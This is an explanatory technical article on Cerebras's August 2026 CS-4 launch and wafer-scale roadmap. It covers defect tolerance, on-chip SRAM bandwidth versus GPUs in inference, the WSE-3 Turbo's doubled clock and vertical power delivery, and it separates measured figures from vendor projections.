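# The Cerebras CS-4 and Cerebras's wafer-scale roadmap, August 2026

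## What did Cerebras announce in August 2026?

Cerebras Systems is a company in Sunnyvale, California, that builds AI computers around the largest processor on the market. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and its rivals. These chips are a few centimetres across, and data-centre operators connect them by the thousand. Cerebras's processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE), is a single piece of silicon about 21.5 centimetres on a side. Customers can buy the machines or rent time on them over the internet. The main selling point is that a large model generates answers many times faster on Cerebras hardware than on GPUs.

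On 12 August 2026, alongside its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity, some of it already live and the rest under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. The industry measures data centres by the electric power they can supply to machines. On 18 August, at its Supernova event, the company launched the CS-4, a rack that holds three wafer-scale processors. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* pointed out that the rack uses an existing chip. In the press release, Cerebras (2026) said the machine was up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems and promised first shipments before the end of September. The CS-4 is the first rack to use a design called Nexus, whose plug-in modules Cerebras wants to keep using for later processors.

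The last event was on 25 August at Hot Chips, a conference where processor designers explain their work to other engineers. Cerebras described the CS-4's power supply, cooling and wiring, and previewed two successors. According to *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), the company's write-up of the talk, the CS-5 should arrive in 2027 with a new generation of the processor. The CS-6 will stack DRAM, a denser and slower kind of memory, on top of the wafer. Cerebras gave no year for it.

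### Why Cerebras leaves the wafer whole

Chip factories make processors on wafers, round slices of silicon 300 millimetres across. Their printing equipment projects a circuit pattern through a mask, called the reticle, onto one small rectangle at a time, repeating the pattern until identical rectangles, called dies, fill the wafer. A saw then cuts along the scribe lines, the narrow strips between the dies, to separate them into chips.

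The reticle therefore limits the size of a chip. In the registration statement for its share sale, Cerebras said the largest chip before its own was about 840 square millimetres, and big AI GPUs are already close to that size. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, measures 814 square millimetres, and 72 dies of that size fit on one wafer.

Factories usually cut a wafer into dozens of chips. Large AI models do not fit on one such chip, so data centres have to pay for circuit boards, cables and switches to connect many of them. A signal that leaves its chip takes longer and uses more energy than one that stays inside. In the founders' letter that opens its stock-market prospectus, Cerebras (2026) called AI "a communication-bound problem" and concluded that the wafer should be left whole.

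Trimming the wafer leaves a square of 46,225 square millimetres, about the largest that fits in a 300-millimetre circle. The square covers around 65% of the disc, so calling it a "whole wafer" is slightly generous. By comparison, 72 GPU dies cover around 83%, because small rectangles fill a circle better than one large square. Cerebras gives up some silicon at the edge so that data can cross the square without leaving the chip.

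The printing equipment still works one reticle at a time, so the wafer starts as an array of separate dies with gaps, called scribe lines, between them. *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues, 2020) describes this layout on the first WSE, which has 84 identical dies in a 7 by 12 grid. Each die holds thousands of tiles, and each tile has one small processor core, its own memory, and a router with links to the four neighbouring tiles. These links continue across the scribe lines from one die to the next.

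Chipmakers normally use the scribe lines, the narrow gaps between dies, for test structures and then saw through them. According to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, Cerebras worked with its manufacturer, TSMC, to extend the metal wiring over the scribe lines by overlapping the exposures at the edges of neighbouring dies. The wires are less than a millimetre long, and driving a signal over them takes roughly a tenth of the power needed between separate chips. Rocki and colleagues, most of them Cerebras engineers, reported no loss of bandwidth across the scribe lines. Software treats the wafer as one uniform grid of cores.

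### How a chip this large survives its defects

In their letter, the founders also admit that every earlier attempt to commercialise wafer-scale chips had failed. One big reason is that every wafer has some manufacturing defects, scattered more or less at random. If there are $D$ defects per square millimetre and a chip has area $A$, the chance that it has none is about $e^{-DA}$. Cerebras's *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses a reported figure of 0.001 defects per square millimetre for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. At that rate, about 44% of H100-sized chips would have no defects. A chip of 46,225 square millimetres would have about 46 defects on average, and the chance of it having none is around 1 in $10^{20}$.

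Cerebras therefore designed its processor to work despite defects. GPU makers do this too, on a coarser scale. Nvidia's H100 has 144 cores on the silicon but is sold with 132 switched on, so the chip can still be used if a few cores are defective. Smaller cores reduce the amount of silicon lost to each defect. Cerebras estimated that an H100 core takes up about 6.2 square millimetres and one of its own 0.05. It calculated that a full wafer of 72 H100s would have 59 defects and lose 361 square millimetres of silicon, while the WSE-3, the 2024 version of its wafer-sized processor, would have 46 defects and lose 2.2 square millimetres.

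Cerebras calculated a 164-fold advantage from this, which is a bit flattering because part of the gap comes from 72 GPUs covering more silicon than one WSE and so having more defects. Per defect, the ratio is closer to 120. The company also conceded that perhaps half of a chip's area is used for things other than cores, and that a tight cluster of defects could still disable the whole chip. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) reports the same losses but uses the same inputs, so it does not independently confirm them.

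A dead core also leaves a hole in the grid, so the WSE has spare cores and links among the working ones. When testing finds a faulty core, a nearby spare replaces it, and the spare links reconnect the surrounding cores so that the grid appears complete to software. Sean Lie, one of the founders, told WikiChip Fuse that the result "shows up as a single uniformed fabric". Makers of memory chips had used the same technique for years.

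A WSE-3 has 970,000 cores on the silicon, and Cerebras switches on 900,000 of them. By the simple arithmetic above, 46 defects should disable only 46 cores, far fewer than the 70,000 left off. The most likely explanation for much of the difference is that a replacement has to sit near the fault. Nobody knows in advance where faults will occur, so every part of the wafer needs its own spares, and most spares on any given wafer have nothing to replace. (WikiChip Fuse described this arrangement for the first WSE, where spares made up only 1 to 1.5% of the cores.) Even so, 93% of the cores on a WSE-3 are in use, slightly more than the 92% on an H100.

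Cerebras says its yields are comparable to those of ordinary large chips, but it does not give the share of wafers that pass. The company ships the processors in volume, which is better evidence that the method works than the arithmetic is.

*Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) describes another way to build at this scale, in which Tesla cut the dies apart, tested them, and assembled only the good ones into a wafer-sized unit. This keeps out defective dies, but data moves less freely between dies than on an uncut wafer.

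### From the WSE-1 to the WSE-3

Cerebras has made three generations of its wafer-scale processor, all the same size. Since the area cannot grow, each new generation has relied on a finer manufacturing process to fit more transistors into the same space. The WSE-1 appeared in 2019 on TSMC's 16-nanometre process, with 1.2 trillion transistors, close to 400,000 cores and 18 gigabytes of memory. The WSE-2 followed in 2021 at 7 nanometres, with 850,000 cores and 40 gigabytes. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* lists mostly national laboratories and drug companies as its buyers, and the founders concede in their letter that the wider market was not ready. The WSE-3 came in 2024 at 5 nanometres, with 4 trillion transistors, though its 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes were only a small increase over the WSE-2. The CS-1, CS-2 and CS-3 systems each introduced a new generation of chip,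 but the CS-4 uses the WSE-3 Turbo, a WSE-3 with roughly twice the clock speed. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) describes it as "not an all-new WSE design".

### What the machine does when a model answers

Cerebras is selling the CS-4 for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. Training is the earlier step of adjusting the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of one.

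Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the hardware can work on its tokens in parallel. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again at each step. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) explains that arithmetic speed therefore typically limits prefill, while memory often limits decode, and that a long prefill can delay other users' decode if both share the same hardware.

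The processor also rereads the KV ("key-value") cache. The model computes some intermediate results for every token in a text and uses them again when it processes later tokens. Storing these results avoids recomputing them at every step, but the cache grows with the length of the conversation. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of the problem, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters that needs about 320 kibibytes per token. A prompt of 128K tokens (131,072, the length of a long book) then takes up 40 gibibytes. That one conversation would fill nearly all the memory on one Cerebras wafer, not counting the memory needed for the model itself.

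Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer has many smaller sub-networks, called experts, instead of one large block that processes every token, and a router picks a few experts for each token. The processor then reads only a fraction of the weights per token, which makes decode faster. All the weights must still be stored, because the next token may need different experts.

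"Speed" can mean either speed per user or throughput. Speed per user is the number of tokens one person receives each second. If a new token appears every 10 milliseconds, that person gets 100 tokens per second, and a 1,000-token answer takes ten seconds. Throughput is the total across all users. Operators often divide it by the power the machine draws, because power is a large part of their costs.

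The two pull against each other. In decode, a processor can read the weights once and use them for a whole batch of users, so serving many people together yields far more tokens in total. But every step then takes longer, partly because each user brings a separate KV cache that the processor also has to read. Suppose a machine gives a lone user 1,000 tokens per second. With 50 users at once it might give each of them 100. Each user now waits ten times as long, and the operator has five times as many tokens to sell. (The numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real.)

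Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, call speed per user "interactivity". They point out that operators can set up GPUs for almost any point on the trade-off between interactivity and throughput, whereas Cerebras machines cover a narrower range at the fast end. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, is a widely read source on AI chips, though its founder, Dylan Patel, also supplied a friendly quotation for the CS-4 press release. At launch, Cerebras claimed that the CS-4 offers up to twice the CS-3's speed per user and up to ten times its throughput per watt, two claims that need separate evidence.

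### Which of the numbers are measurements

The August announcements mix measured results with less well-established figures, often in the same confident present tense. Cerebras reported that the CS-4 gave one user more than 4,400 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in a comparison with GPUs on identical prompts. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes under a quarter of a second. Cerebras took the measurements itself, and it says in a footnote that results vary with the model, the length of the text and the configuration. Cerebras (2026) credited the "up to 30 times" chart in its launch post to both Artificial Analysis, an outside benchmarking firm, and its own tests, but the caption does not show which data came from which source.

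Other figures are extrapolations from Cerebras's internal tests to conditions it had not measured. The launch post gives the CS-4's speed as more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion parameters. This reads like a specification, and only the small print under the chart gives the source as "extrapolation from internal benchmarking". The tenfold gain in throughput per watt is also partly a projection, since its chart caption cites "internal benchmarking and projections".

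Other claims are targets for systems that Cerebras has yet to build or finish, including the CS-5's 10,000 tokens per second per user and everything about the CS-6. Cerebras attaches the usual legal warning that actual results could differ materially. It wants the CS-5 to reach 3 million tokens per second per megawatt on the largest models, but ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), written live during the talk, omitted "per second", which leaves the number without a clear meaning. The 600 megawatts are a mixed case, because the total combines sites that were already running in August with sites that Cerebras only had under contract, and the company did not say how much capacity was in each group.

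## Why does memory on the chip make a model answer faster?

A GPU typically has about 100 megabytes of memory on the chip itself, according to *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), while a large model has tens or hundreds of gigabytes of weights. GPUs therefore keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips right beside the processor, and fetch them again for every token. A Cerebras wafer keeps them in SRAM, a faster memory made of the same transistors as the processor. Each core has 48 kilobytes of SRAM and reads only its own share, so 900,000 cores can read at the same time.

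### Decode does little arithmetic per byte

Engineers call the number of operations a processor performs for each byte it moves to or from memory the arithmetic intensity:

$$I = \frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{bytes moved}}$$

Decode mostly consists of multiplying large matrices of weights by a single vector, the list of numbers that represents the current token. The processor uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, then doesn't need it again until the next token. If a weight takes up $b$ bytes, the intensity is about $2/b$ operations per byte, which is about 1 for 16-bit weights and 4 for 4-bit weights. Prefill performs far more operations per byte read, because all the tokens in a prompt can share each read.

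A chip also has a balance point, its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. When a workload does fewer operations per byte than this, the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data. Nvidia lists its Rubin GPU at 35 petaflops (35 quadrillion operations per second) of 4-bit arithmetic and 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so its balance point is about 1,800 operations per byte. Decoding for one user takes only about 4 operations per byte, which leaves more than 99% of Rubin's arithmetic capacity idle.

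*Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts the balance point of the WSE-3 at 0.74. At full speed, its memory delivers data faster than the cores can use it, even in decode. The calculation uses 15.6 petaflops for the wafer, while Cerebras advertises 125. The advertised figure assumes that seven out of eight weights are zeros that the cores can skip. Cerebras has not disclosed a figure without that assumption, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Even with 125 petaflops, the balance point would be only about 6.

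### The bandwidth ceiling

If the processor has to read all the active weights and the KV cache for each token, memory sets an upper limit on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second for one user} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

Cerebras used the open model gpt-oss-120b in its own speed test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers for this model. Each token uses only 5.1 billion of them, because the router picks 4 of the 128 experts in each layer. OpenAI stores the experts at 4.25 bits per weight. The size of the published file implies that the other weights, mainly attention and the output layer, take up 16 bits each. The active experts come to about 1.9 gigabytes and everything else to about 3.1, so a token needs around 5 gigabytes of weights.

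The KV cache comes on top. Half of the model's layers look back only 128 tokens, which keeps the cache small: at 16 bits per number, a 4,000-token conversation adds about 0.15 gigabytes. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens it adds 4.8 gigabytes, which nearly halves the ceiling. For a short conversation, the figures are roughly these:

| | Rubin GPU | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM | 44 GB of SRAM |
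| Bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 43,200 TB/s |
| Time to read 5 GB | 260 microseconds | 0.12 microseconds |
| Ceiling for one user | 3,800 tokens/s | 8.6 million tokens/s |

The figure for the wafer's bandwidth comes from ServeTheHome. Nvidia originally aimed for 22 terabytes per second with Rubin, and Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* linked the lower current specification to trouble at memory suppliers. Cerebras's marketing figure of roughly 2,000 times Rubin's bandwidth matches the original target. The ratio is 2,250 with the current specification.

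Actual speeds are far below these ceilings. Cerebras measured a little over 4,400 tokens per second on the CS-4, about 0.05% of the wafer's limit. The Next Web notes that Cerebras did not name the GPUs in its comparison. If the CS-4 is 30 times as fast as those GPUs, they gave each user about 150 tokens per second, which would be 4% of Rubin's ceiling.

The 8.6 million figure is unrealistic because it would require every core on the wafer to read memory for the same token at once. gpt-oss-120b takes up 65 gigabytes and does not fit on one wafer. A token also has to pass through the layers in order, so most cores are not working on it at any given time. Even if all the cores could work on it together, they would reach their arithmetic limit at about 3 million tokens per second, before they reached their bandwidth limit.

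A more realistic estimate starts from a single core, which at its rated speed can read its entire 48 kilobytes in about a microsecond. Suppose each layer's attention weights and experts sit on different cores, so that a token waits for two such reads per layer. Over 36 layers, those reads take at most about 72 microseconds. At 4,400 tokens per second, each token takes 227 microseconds, so even on these generous assumptions the CS-4 spends less than a third of that time reading memory.

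### Where the rest of the time goes

The time per token has two parts:

$$t_{\text{token}} = \frac{\text{bytes read}}{\text{bandwidth}} + t_{\text{delay}}$$

More bandwidth shortens only the first part. The second part is the time the processor spends waiting for things other than memory. Much of that wait arises because each layer depends on the one before it, and each token on the previous token. A delay of one microsecond in each of the model's 36 layers adds 36 microseconds per token.

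On GPUs, much of the delay comes from links between chips. To answer a single user faster, operators split every layer across several GPUs, so that each reads only part of the weights. The GPUs then have to combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. According to Cerebras, this requires turning the data into a serial stream for the cable, passing it through switches, waiting for the slowest chip and coordinating it all in software. The company says this can take as long as the computation when there are few users. Cerebras has an interest in saying so, but WaferLLM, a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, also describes communication between GPUs as a bottleneck that is hard to remove.

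A wafer avoids the cables but has a smaller version of the same problem. Its cores also need to combine partial results, and a message travels from neighbour to neighbour across a grid of 762 by 1,172 cores. Reaching a distant core can take 1,000 times as long as reading local memory. Spreading a layer over more cores gives each one less data to read, but the messages must travel further.

Beyond some point, using more cores makes the wafer slower. In the WaferLLM tests on a WSE-2, Llama 3 8B (Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters) decoded at 2,700 tokens per second on a square of 420 by 420 cores. On 660 by 660 cores, about two and a half times as many, the speed dropped to 2,243 tokens per second. Du, Mai and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on the newer WSE-3 in *WaferTetris*. As they gave individual steps of the model more cores, the time each step took fell, levelled off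 and then rose again.

WaferLLM is also the best published evidence of how a huge bandwidth advantage becomes a much smaller speed advantage. It compares the WSE-2, running inference software written for the study, with Nvidia's A100, a GPU made on the same 7-nanometre process. The paper puts the wafer's bandwidth at about 7,000 times a GPU's. On one large matrix-vector multiplication, the operation that dominates decode, the wafer was 606 times as fast, taking 2 microseconds against 1.2 milliseconds. On complete models, it was 32 times as fast for Llama 3 8B (2,480 tokens per second against 78) and 39 times as fast for Llama 2 13B.

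These results also show that the A100 read about 1.7 terabytes per second from memory in the single multiplication, while the wafer read about 1,000. When running Llama 3 8B, the A100 read about 1.3 terabytes per second, but the wafer fell to about 40, out of a rated 22,000. The A100 was already close to its memory's maximum speed. Memory speed was no longer what limited the wafer, which was spending its time on other things.

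He and colleagues say the first loss, from 7,000 to 606, happens because cores cannot fully overlap reading with arithmetic, cores at the edges are underused, and some messages travel long distances. For whole models they add two more causes. First, each core has so little memory that the software has to place different layers in different regions of the wafer, and while a token is in one region the others may be idle. They estimate that this cuts utilisation by a factor of five. Second, Llama's layers are fairly narrow because they were designed with GPUs in mind, and a narrow layer is hard to divide across hundreds of thousands of cores.

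So a 30-fold gain from 2,000 times the bandwidth is about what one would expect. The research used an older wafer and an older GPU, so it cannot confirm Cerebras's figure for the CS-4, but it found the same kind of gap. Reading from on-chip memory is so fast that it adds very little to the response time, which then depends on how well Cerebras can cut the remaining delays.

### Serving many users at once

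Batching uses GPU arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. When $B$ users share each read of the weights, the arithmetic intensity of an ordinary layer rises almost $B$-fold, while the time spent reading weights stays the same.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less from serving many users at once, because different users' tokens need different experts. Suppose that 64 people use gpt-oss-120b on one Rubin GPU and that the router picks experts at random. Together, their tokens would need about 111 of the 128 experts in each layer, so the GPU would read around 56 gigabytes per step instead of 5. The ceiling for each user would drop from 3,800 tokens per second to about 340, while the combined ceiling for all 64 would rise to about 22,000. This estimate ignores the users' KV caches, which would lower both figures.

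A wafer gains little from sharing reads between users, because reading takes so little of its time. It can instead serve more users by using regions that would otherwise be idle. While one user's token is in layer 20, another user's token can be in layer 5, on different cores. This is called pipelining, and up to a point it adds users without slowing down existing ones.

This required new software. A GPU system relies on a host computer to decide which requests join the next batch, but on a wafer each exchange with the host takes about 7,000 clock cycles, and the grid has no shared memory from which one scheduler could direct all the cores. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving these decisions to the host would take up 65 to 78% of every decode step. Its software, a successor to WaferLLM from the same group, works out in advance which cores each decision can affect and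 builds the handling into those cores' programs. The router's choice of expert then travels with the token as a few extra bytes. On two smaller models, this added only 25 to 40 microseconds per token.

They tested it on CS-3 hardware against Nvidia's H200, a GPU two generations older than Rubin. For gpt-oss-120b with about 4,000 tokens of context, they compared eight CS-3s with 160 H200s, which have roughly the same rated power:

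| Setting | System | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for speed | CS-3 | 1,647 | 58,305 |
| Tuned for speed | H200 | 276 | 5,523 |
| Tuned for throughput | CS-3 | 564 | 158,701 |
| Tuned for throughput | H200 | 107 | 137,536 |

In the fast setting, the wafers served about 35 users at once, close to one per layer. WaferLLM, which does not pipeline users in this way, was slightly faster for a single user (1,742 tokens per second) but produced only 2,843 tokens per second in total.

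When both systems were configured for throughput, the wafers' lead in total output shrank from more than tenfold to 15%. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because batching offsets the GPU's greatest weakness, its slower memory access. But the wafers' slower setting still gave each user twice the speed of the H200s' fastest setting, and I consider that the stronger result for Cerebras.

The CS-3 figures in the table are partly calculated, because He and colleagues measured the model's components on two wafers and used those measurements to estimate the performance of eight. The H200 totals assume perfect scaling from one group of GPUs to many, which favours the GPUs. The result also depends on the model. On Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, the wafers produced only 58% of the GPUs' total when both were set up to maximise throughput. In prefill, which is limited by arithmetic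 speed, the H200s' total speed on gpt-oss-120b prompts was about 22 times that of the wafers.

Larger batches can even reduce a wafer's total output. When Qwen3.5-9B went from two to four users per pipeline stage, each layer needed four times as many cores. Far fewer layers then fitted side by side, and total output fell from 29,700 to 10,100 tokens per second.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

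Speculative decoding partly avoids the problem of generating one token at a time. A small, quick draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. With the right acceptance rule, the output follows the same probabilities as if the large model had worked alone.

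If each guess has an independent chance $a$ of passing, a draft of $k$ tokens yields on average

$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens per pass. Four guesses with an 80% chance each give about 3.4. The large model's weights and the delays between its layers then count once for several tokens, so the method helps wafers as well as GPUs. It also lets a system exceed the ceiling calculated earlier, which assumed one token per pass. The gain is smaller when the draft model guesses badly, and in a mixture-of-experts model the extra tokens may call for extra experts. MeshRT's design could handle the accept-or-reject step on the wafer, but its developers have only built and tested batching and expert routing.

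### What SRAM costs

SRAM takes up a lot of silicon because a standard cell needs six transistors to store one bit, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. Xie and colleagues estimated in May that memory occupies half of the WSE-3's area, yet it holds only 44 gigabytes. An HBM stack, which covers little more than a square centimetre, holds 36 gigabytes. A GPU with eight stacks has 288 gigabytes, six and a half times as much as the wafer.

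Finer manufacturing no longer fits much more SRAM on a wafer. The WSE-3 has about 50% more transistors than the WSE-2 but only 10% more memory. The same analysts say that SRAM cells on TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process are no smaller than at 5 nanometres. Cerebras can still add SRAM to a wafer, but only by giving up area that the cores could use.

Software cannot use all 44 gigabytes for data either, because each core's 48 kilobytes must also hold its program, which leaves roughly 40 kilobytes for data. In MeshRT, every core keeps a complete copy of its program in its own memory, which is one reason gpt-oss-120b, at 65 gigabytes, took eight wafers with a combined 352 gigabytes.

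Some of the waste comes from layout. Du and colleagues found that WaferLLM left about 40% of the available cores on a WSE-3 unused when running Llama 3.1 8B, because it arranges the work in rectangles that do not fit together neatly. Their software, WaferTetris, allows irregular shapes. Using the recovered cores raised the speed per user by at most 10%, but the extra memory increased the longest conversation that fitted in their tests from 44,000 to 80,000 tokens.

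The wafer's speed depends on the model's weights already being stored on it. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling AI hardware, includes the case of a 180-billion-parameter model whose 360 gigabytes of weights have to stream in from outside. For a single user, five of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs would need 21.5 milliseconds per token and a WSE-3 would need 300 milliseconds. The WSE-3 figure looks optimistic, because it is based on a link of 1.2 terabytes per second. Xie, Nanos and Kan give the CS-3's external bandwidth as 1.2 terabits per second, an eighth of that, which would mean 2.4 seconds per token. Cerebras therefore spreads large models over several wafers and leaves the weights in place.

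## How does the same chip run twice as fast?

The WSE-3 Turbo in the CS-4 has no more transistors, cores or memory than the WSE-3 of 2024. It moves data and does arithmetic twice as fast:

| | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 5 nm |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Cores in use | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Compute (sparse FP16) | 125 petaflops | 250 petaflops |
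| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Bandwidth between cores | 26.7 PB/s | 53.5 PB/s |
| Bandwidth off the wafer | 1.2 Tb/s | 2.4 Tb/s |

"FP16" means that each number uses 16 bits, and "sparse" means that the figure includes operations on zeros, which the cores skip. At the eight-to-one ratio of sparse to ordinary performance that Xie and colleagues used for the WSE-3, the Turbo would reach about 31 petaflops on ordinary data. The Next Web gives 25, which implies a ratio of ten to one. The WSE-2 had that ratio, as Gwennap reported 7.5 petaflops against an advertised 75. The choice of ratio does not affect the comparison between the WSE-3 and the Turbo.

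### Twice as many steps per second

A processor works in time with a clock, an electrical signal that pulses a billion or more times a second. On each pulse, or cycle, a core can read from its memory, do some arithmetic and pass data to a neighbour. Doubling the clock speed doubles all these rates but adds no memory cells, so the SRAM stays at 44 gigabytes. ServeTheHome, The Next Web, and Xie and colleagues all concluded that Cerebras had doubled the clock. Cerebras mentioned only "higher operating frequencies" in its launch post and gave no number.

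The memory bandwidth offers a way to estimate it. Belli and De Sensi (2026), in *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, describe how a WSE-3 core can make two 8-byte reads and one 8-byte write per cycle, 24 bytes in total. The WSE-3's clock would then be

$$\frac{21.6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes/s}}{900{,}000 \times 24\ \text{bytes}} = 1.0\ \text{GHz}$$

and the Turbo's 2 GHz. If Cerebras counts only the reads, the answers are 1.5 and 3 GHz. Belli and De Sensi themselves use a nominal 875 MHz for the WSE-3, while The Next Web passes on an estimate from The Register, a technology news site, of 1.4 GHz for the WSE-3 and 2.8 for the Turbo. So the doubling is much better established than the clock speed itself. (If 1 GHz is right, a third of the advertised bandwidth is for writing, and the Turbo can read weights at only 28.8 petabytes per second.)

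The faster clock speeds up the arithmetic and the messages between cores as well as memory reads. Cerebras's press release called memory bandwidth "the determining factor" in speed, but reading memory takes up only a small part of the time per token, so a chip with twice the bandwidth and the same clock would gain far less.

Research on physical simulations supports this. Belli and De Sensi timed most of their programs by counting cycles in a simulator and dividing by the clock speed. When they ran one of the programs on a real CS-3, the times matched closely. Similarly, *Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling*, a 2022 paper on simulation software for an earlier wafer, includes a performance model in which speed depends only on the clock and on how much work each core has. Delays outside the wafer don't shrink automatically, so Cerebras had to shorten the links between wafers separately.

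### Why power roughly doubles

Each time a circuit switches on, the power supply has to charge its wires and transistors. When the circuit switches off, that charge drains away and its energy becomes heat. The power this takes is called dynamic power:

$$P_{\text{dynamic}} = \alpha\, C\, V^2 f$$

Here $C$ is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the circuits hold at a given voltage, $V$ is the voltage, $f$ is the clock frequency, and $\alpha$ is the share of circuits that switch in a typical cycle. The WSE-3 and the Turbo have the same circuits, so $C$ is the same, and the same program gives roughly the same $\alpha$. Doubling $f$ at the same voltage therefore doubles dynamic power.

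Raising a chip's clock speed usually requires raising its voltage too. A signal must get through a chain of transistors before the next clock pulse arrives, and transistors switch faster at higher voltage. If doubling the clock had required 20% more voltage, dynamic power would have grown by a factor of $2 \times 1.2^2 \approx 2.9$. ServeTheHome expected something like this and thought it would be impressive if Cerebras had avoided it.

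Cerebras reported after its Hot Chips talk that the CS-4 delivers "nearly twice as much power at almost the same voltage", which fits the formula quite well. Transistors that are not switching also leak some current, and this leakage does not grow with clock speed. If leakage made up a fifth of the WSE-3's power (a hypothetical share), doubling the clock speed would multiply total power by 1.8.

Cerebras's launch material does not explain how the transistors could run twice as fast at almost the same voltage. The most likely reason is that the WSE-3 ran well below the speed its transistors could reach, because the CS-3 could not supply enough power or cooling to run it faster. *Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling* provides some supporting evidence from an earlier wafer. Its simulations kept the cores so busy that power delivery limited their speed, and adjusting the clock, current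 and voltage made them about 30% faster.

### The last half millimetre

Power is voltage times current, so a chip that runs at a low voltage needs an enormous current. In a filmed interview, *Cerebras CS-3 wafer-scale million-core AI chip* (2025), Cerebras's chief architect Michael James put the CS-3 at roughly 25 kilowatts and 30,000 amperes, which implies about 0.83 volts. Now suppose that a Turbo wafer takes 45 kilowatts at 0.8 volts. The current is

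$$I = \frac{45{,}000\ \text{W}}{0.8\ \text{V}} \approx 56{,}000\ \text{A}$$

Every conductor has some resistance $R$ and turns $I^2R$ of power into heat. If the whole current passed through one millionth of an ohm, it would lose about 3.2 kilowatts, 7% of the total. The voltage would also fall by $IR$, or 0.056 volts, before the current reached the transistors. At the CS-3's 30,000 amperes, the same resistance would waste only 0.9 kilowatts. Because the loss grows with the square of the current, a supply that was adequate for the WSE-3 could be far too wasteful for the Turbo.

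The voltage drop may matter as much as the heat. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so engineers have to leave a safety margin by raising the supply voltage or lowering the clock. An Intel white paper on power delivery (2026) describes how added resistance tightens these voltage margins. Cutting the resistance leaves more of the voltage for the transistors, which probably helps explain why the Turbo needs almost no increase in supply voltage.

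Carrying the power at a high voltage as close to the chip as possible reduces this loss. The CS-4's front power supplies deliver 54.5 volts, so 45 kilowatts requires only about 830 amperes. At that current, a resistance of one millionth of an ohm wastes less than a watt. Converters near the chip lower the voltage and raise the current, so only the path between them and the chip has to carry tens of thousands of amperes.

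On most boards, the converters sit beside the processor, and current flows sideways to it through the board's copper layers. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power, contrasts this with vertical delivery, in which the converters sit underneath. Cerebras says the current travels about 50 millimetres on GPU boards and 0.5 in the CS-4. A wafer all but requires vertical delivery, because a die in the middle has other dies on all four sides. Current from converters at the edge would have to cross about 10 centimetres of silicon to reach the centre.

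Vicor, an American company that makes power converters, gave typical resistances for each arrangement in *The Need for New AI Processor Power Delivery* (Gendron, 2019). They were 400 millionths of an ohm (micro-ohms) for a conventional board, 50 with Vicor's converters beside the processor, and 5 with converters underneath. Vicor was selling the second and third arrangements, but a later survey of the field, *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), reports a similar 5 to 7 micro-ohms for converters underneath.

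These resistances are for a single processor, while a wafer can spread its current over many parallel paths. According to Xie and colleagues, the CS-3 has 84 Vicor converters, one for each die. If the CS-4 also has 84, each carries about 670 amperes in the 45-kilowatt example:

| Where the converters sit | Resistance per path | Voltage drop | Loss over the whole wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a conventional board | 400 micro-ohms | 0.27 V | 15 kW |
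| Close beside the chip | 50 micro-ohms | 0.03 V | 1.9 kW |
| Underneath the chip | 5 micro-ohms | 0.003 V | 0.2 kW |

The top row would be impractical because a third of the voltage would be lost before it reached the silicon. The CS-4 accounts for only part of the improvement from top to bottom, because Cerebras measures its hundredfold reduction in distance against GPU boards, and the CS-3 already used vertical delivery. The CS-3's converters lowered the voltage from 12 volts to about 1 volt on one side of a circuit board, and the current passed through the board and a flexible connector to the wafer on the other side. The CS-4 has no circuit board between the converters and the wafer. Cerebras did not give the CS-3's distance or resistance, so outsiders can't tell how much of the extra power depends on this change and how much on the rack's larger power supplies and improved cooling.

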